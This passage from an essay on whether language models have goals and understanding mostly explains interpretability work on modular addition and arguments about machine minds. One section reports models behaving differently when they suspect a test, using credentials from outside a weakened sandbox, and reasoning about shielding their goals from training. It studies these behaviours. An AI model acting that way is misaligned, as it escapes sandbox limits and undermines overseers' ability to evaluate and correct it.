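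Better evidence for an underlying agent would be a single goal that persists while the network plays many different characters, especially a goal that none of them would have. Another would be an internal state that steers behaviour towards some outcome and that researchers can edit without changing the character's personality. If editing the representations of the character always changed the goals too, that would favour the persona view. Marks and colleagues don't think the present evidence settles the matter. They also warn that the evidence researchers find may be biased towards their own view, because representations that survive from early training may be easier to interpret than new ones.

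### Models that suspect a test

Behavioural tests of goals work best if the model doesn't know it is being tested. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, says more often than other recent Claude models that it suspects a test, and that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of the model considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases in one of the institute's tests.

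Suppose a model without a harmful goal would behave well in a test with probability 0.99. A model with a harmful goal might behave well with probability 0.30 if it believed the situation was real, and 0.95 if it suspected a test. If we start with a probability of 0.50 that the model has no harmful goal, good behaviour raises that to 0.77 if the model didn't suspect a test, but only to 0.51 if it did.

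A model's suspicion that it is being tested isn't itself evidence of a harmful goal, since a harmless model could also notice that a scenario looks artificial, but it makes good results less informative. In one set of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computer environment) in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. The newer model may be that much better behaved, but some of the difference could come from its recognising the tests.

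Training might have a similar problem. Apollo Research, an AI safety laboratory, reported in October 2026 that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. The CoinRun agent did not know it was in training, so moving a few coins was enough to change what it learned to seek. A model that knew it was in training might collect the coins to preserve some other goal.

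Internal evidence is more valuable in these cases because researchers can try to change the model's suspicion that it is being tested. If they could find and suppress its representation of "this is a test", they could check whether the model still behaves well. They would first have to show that they had found the right representation and hadn't just disrupted the model. Their tools may also miss some of the suspicion, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method seems to have done in the blackmail test.

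## Checking what a complete explanation would change

With better tools, researchers may one day be able to explain a whole model, including anything it suspects about being tested. Some people expect that such an explanation would show that the model has no mind. In a *New Yorker* article that Cappelen and Dever quote, the writer Cal Newport argues that now we know how ChatGPT performs its feats, we can see that it imitates and doesn't create. He overstates how much we know, but his inference might still be good if we did know. The opposite argument is that a model may well think because nobody can explain it. We can test Newport's inference on a network that researchers can largely explain.

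### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add numbers modulo 113. This means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. The network learned from 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and eventually got nearly all the others right.

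It does this by placing the numbers on circles. With 7 numbers instead of 113, the number *a* would sit at an angle of 2π*a*/7, and the network would store the cosine and sine of that angle. So 3 becomes (−0.90, 0.43) and 6 becomes (0.62, −0.78). To add the angles, the network uses two rules from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

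For 3 and 6 these give (−0.22, 0.97), which is where 2 sits on the circle. The network then gives each possible answer *c* a score:

score(c) = cos(2π(a + b − c)/7)

| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for 3 + 6 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The score is highest at 2 because 3 + 6 − 2 is 7, a full turn of the circle.

With 113 numbers, one circle would hardly be enough, because the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, each with the numbers in a different order, and adds up the scores. Only the right answer scores 1 on all five. A weighted sum of these five scores accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs. The network did much worse when the researchers removed any one of the five from its outputs, and better when they removed everything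 except the five. The explanation isn't quite complete, because 79 of the 512 neurons don't closely fit a formula based on a single circle.

On our working definition, this network understands addition modulo 113, though that is a very small thing to understand. Its circles represent how the numbers wrap around, and it uses them to answer sums it was not trained on. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* uses the term "principled understanding" for cases like this, where a model stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact circuit that connects them. Our only good reason to say that the network understands addition is that researchers explained how it works, which counts against the view that an explanation leaves no room for understanding.

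### Why the explanation took nothing away

Whether the network understands addition depends on what it contains, what it does and perhaps how it came to be that way. The researchers changed none of these by working out how the finished network adds, so they didn't change whether it understands addition. For the same reason, a network can't gain a mind because people lose the explanation of how it works.

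Explaining a system better would not take away its beliefs, even if interpretationism is right. On that view, a system has beliefs because attributing them is the best way to explain its behaviour. If a better explanation does without the beliefs, it would have been just as good before anyone found it, so the system never had them and we were mistaken to attribute them.

The network did change during training. For roughly the first 1,400 passes through the training data, it memorised the sums it had seen. Over the next 8,000, it developed its circles, although its answers to new sums hardly improved. It then lost the memorised answers and, by about the 14,000th pass, was getting new sums right. If it came to understand addition, it did so during those passes, regardless of whether anyone was examining it.

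An explanation can still change our evidence a great deal. Suppose researchers had stopped training after 1,400 passes and explained the network at that point. It already got its training sums right, as the finished network does, but they would have found that it stored the answers, as Block's lookup table does. They should then have concluded that it didn't understand addition.

We therefore can't decide in advance that any explanation will count against understanding. Suppose we think a network is equally likely to have a general method or a table of answers. If finding the method would make us 90 per cent confident that it understands, and finding the table would make us 10 per cent confident, our confidence now should be

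0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

Someone who would end up at 10 per cent in either case should be at 10 per cent already, without waiting for the explanation. They must have some other reason for doubt, perhaps a belief that no mechanism could understand anything.

### Clocks and pizzas

Two networks can give the same answers by different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many small networks to add modulo 59. They used the name "clock" for the method that Nanda and colleagues had described, and argued that networks with a slightly different design use another method, the "pizza".

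A clock network adds the two angles, which requires it to multiply. A pizza network finds the point halfway between the two numbers. For all pairs with the same total, this point lies on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can find the total by working out which slice of the pizza the point is in. With 7 numbers, the score would be

score(c) = |cos(π(a − b)/7)| × cos(2π(a + b − c)/7)

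The first factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Both 4 + 5 and 3 + 6 make 2, but in a pizza network the right answer scores 0.90 for the first sum and 0.22 for the second. The second score is low because 3 and 6 are almost opposite each other, which puts the halfway point near the centre, where the slices are hard to tell apart. A clock network would score 1 for both. Pizza networks compensate by using several circles. One of them got 32.8 per cent of sums right when the researchers left it one circle and 91.4 per cent when they left it three.

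Both kinds of network get every sum right when they use all their circles, so we could tell them apart by their scores but not by their answers alone. It would be odd to say that only one kind understands addition, since both use a circle that captures how the numbers wrap around. A network can therefore use a method we didn't expect and still understand the subject. We should be less confident that the networks Zhong and colleagues could not explain understand addition. Only about a third of their single-layer networks arranged the numbers in neat circles.

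Later research suggests that these networks may not use the clock. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined a supposed clock network from the earlier study. At the stage where it should have differed from a pizza network, they found almost the same pattern of activity in both. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

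*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats all these methods as versions of one strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each circle in a network gives similar but less precise information about a number. The researchers still don't know why networks of some designs use far fewer circles than others. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) returns to the question of exactly how a network combines its circles into a working method.

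Researchers have revised their explanation of how networks perform one of the simplest and most closely studied tasks in the field several times since 2023. Every revision has kept the claim that these networks use a general method rather than a table of answers, but the claim that some of them add angles as a clock does may not survive. We can be more confident in an attribution that doesn't depend on the finer details of the explanation.

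### "Just" matrix multiplication

A sceptic could accept all this and still deny that any network understands anything. The strongest argument for this is that anyone with a language model's weights can calculate its output by multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) and doing a few other simple operations. We also know how training set those weights. We can therefore causally explain every word the model produces without referring to beliefs or understanding, so the sceptic concludes that we have no reason to add mental states. The same reasoning worked for ELIZA, since nobody who knows its rules needs to suppose that it understood its users.

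People usually put the point more crudely, by calling language models "just" autocomplete. Cappelen and Dever collect examples and reply that even if a model is autocomplete, it doesn't follow that it is only that. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but he is other things too. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, and it is still worth a hundred dollars.

They also consider a sceptic who adds that text prediction fully explains everything a model does. They reply that nobody has shown this. They also argue that if "everything" includes understanding our questions, the sceptic has explained the model's understanding and can't also deny it, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has simply assumed that the model doesn't understand. This second reply seems too quick, because a sceptic could describe the behaviour neutrally, as strings of words, and ask why explaining it requires anything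 more than text prediction.

Text prediction describes a model's training, which minimised errors in predicting tokens. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring from this training that the model only predicts tokens. The inference leaves out the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. It also treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. The addition network was trained to give the right answer, and nobody could have learned from that objective that it would use circles.

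Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, respond to the neutral sceptic more directly. They call arguments from a model's training or mechanism "etiological" (concerning causes). Some of these arguments are meant to show that mental states are superfluous, but they succeed only if the mechanical explanation competes with the mental one and is better.

Low-level and high-level explanations often don't compete. We can explain why somebody reaches for a glass by describing her neurons or by saying that she is thirsty, and few people think the first explanation refutes the second. Similarly, the addition network adds numbers on a circle *by* multiplying matrices. Predicting tokens needn't exclude reasoning either. A model can predict the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" by solving a small logic problem, although it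 might have memorised this one.

The mechanical explanation isn't always better either. "It multiplies matrices" assumes less, but it is equally true of a model that answers correctly, one that answers wrongly and one with random weights that produces gibberish, so we can't use it to predict what a model will get right. If we know that a network uses the pizza method, we can predict that it will separate right from wrong answers less clearly for 3 + 6 than for 4 + 5.

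Other etiological arguments are meant to show that a model's history rules out mental states. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues argued that a language model's text can't be based on any model of the reader's state of mind, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might learn to represent people's intentions anyway, since this would help it predict what they write. They add that we seldom know which kinds of history a mental state requires.

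Grzankowski and colleagues also discuss another kind of debunking argument, which starts from a model's failures. Suppose a student does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. We would start to doubt that she understands arithmetic, and they agree that similar failures can count against a model. But some failures have other explanations. A model may miscount the letters in "strawberry" because it receives the word as "str", "aw" and "berry". People also make strange mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many of us say "two" without noticing that it was Noah.

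Grzankowski and colleagues concede that training on human descriptions of experience plausibly explains why models report conscious experiences, so in that case the mechanical explanation does compete with the mental one. They also accept that someone who attributed a mind to ELIZA should change their view after learning how it works. They defend "modest inflationism", the view that we can attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to models if we understand these in undemanding ways, but should be much more cautious about attributing consciousness.

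They support this partly by pointing to how readily people attribute such states to models. That is weak evidence, because a short video presenting models as companions led people to attribute more mental capacities to them. Their replies to the etiological arguments are stronger, but these show only that a machine that multiplies matrices can also have beliefs. Whether a particular model has beliefs depends on what else we find.

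### Findings that should change our confidence

We can judge each finding by its likelihood ratio. The finding that a model multiplies matrices has a ratio of 1, because every network under discussion does this.

| Finding about a network | Confidence that it understands the subject |
|---|---|
| It works by matrix multiplication, or began as a next-token predictor | Stays the same |
| It uses a general method, but not the one people use | Stays the same or rises |
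| It uses the same internal model in many new cases, and edits to that model have the predicted effects | Rises |
| It retrieves stored answers, or relies on a cue that only happens to go with the right answer | Falls |
| It fails on simple variations, and nothing about how it receives the question explains why | Falls |
| Its training text contained the test answers | Returns to what it was before the test |

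A large model will often fit several of these rows at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* concludes that sophisticated mechanisms exist alongside crude ones in the same model. If researchers find that a model has memorised the answer to 7 × 8, we should be less confident that it calculates that answer, but the finding is little evidence about whether it can multiply two six-digit numbers.

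When a network has both a general method and stored answers, researchers can disable one and see what happens. Nanda and colleagues removed the five circles' contribution from their network's outputs at different stages of training, and tested it on the sums it had trained on. Early in training, the network could still answer them without the circles because it was relying on stored answers. As training went on, it did worse and worse without the circles, even though the intact network answered those sums as well as before.
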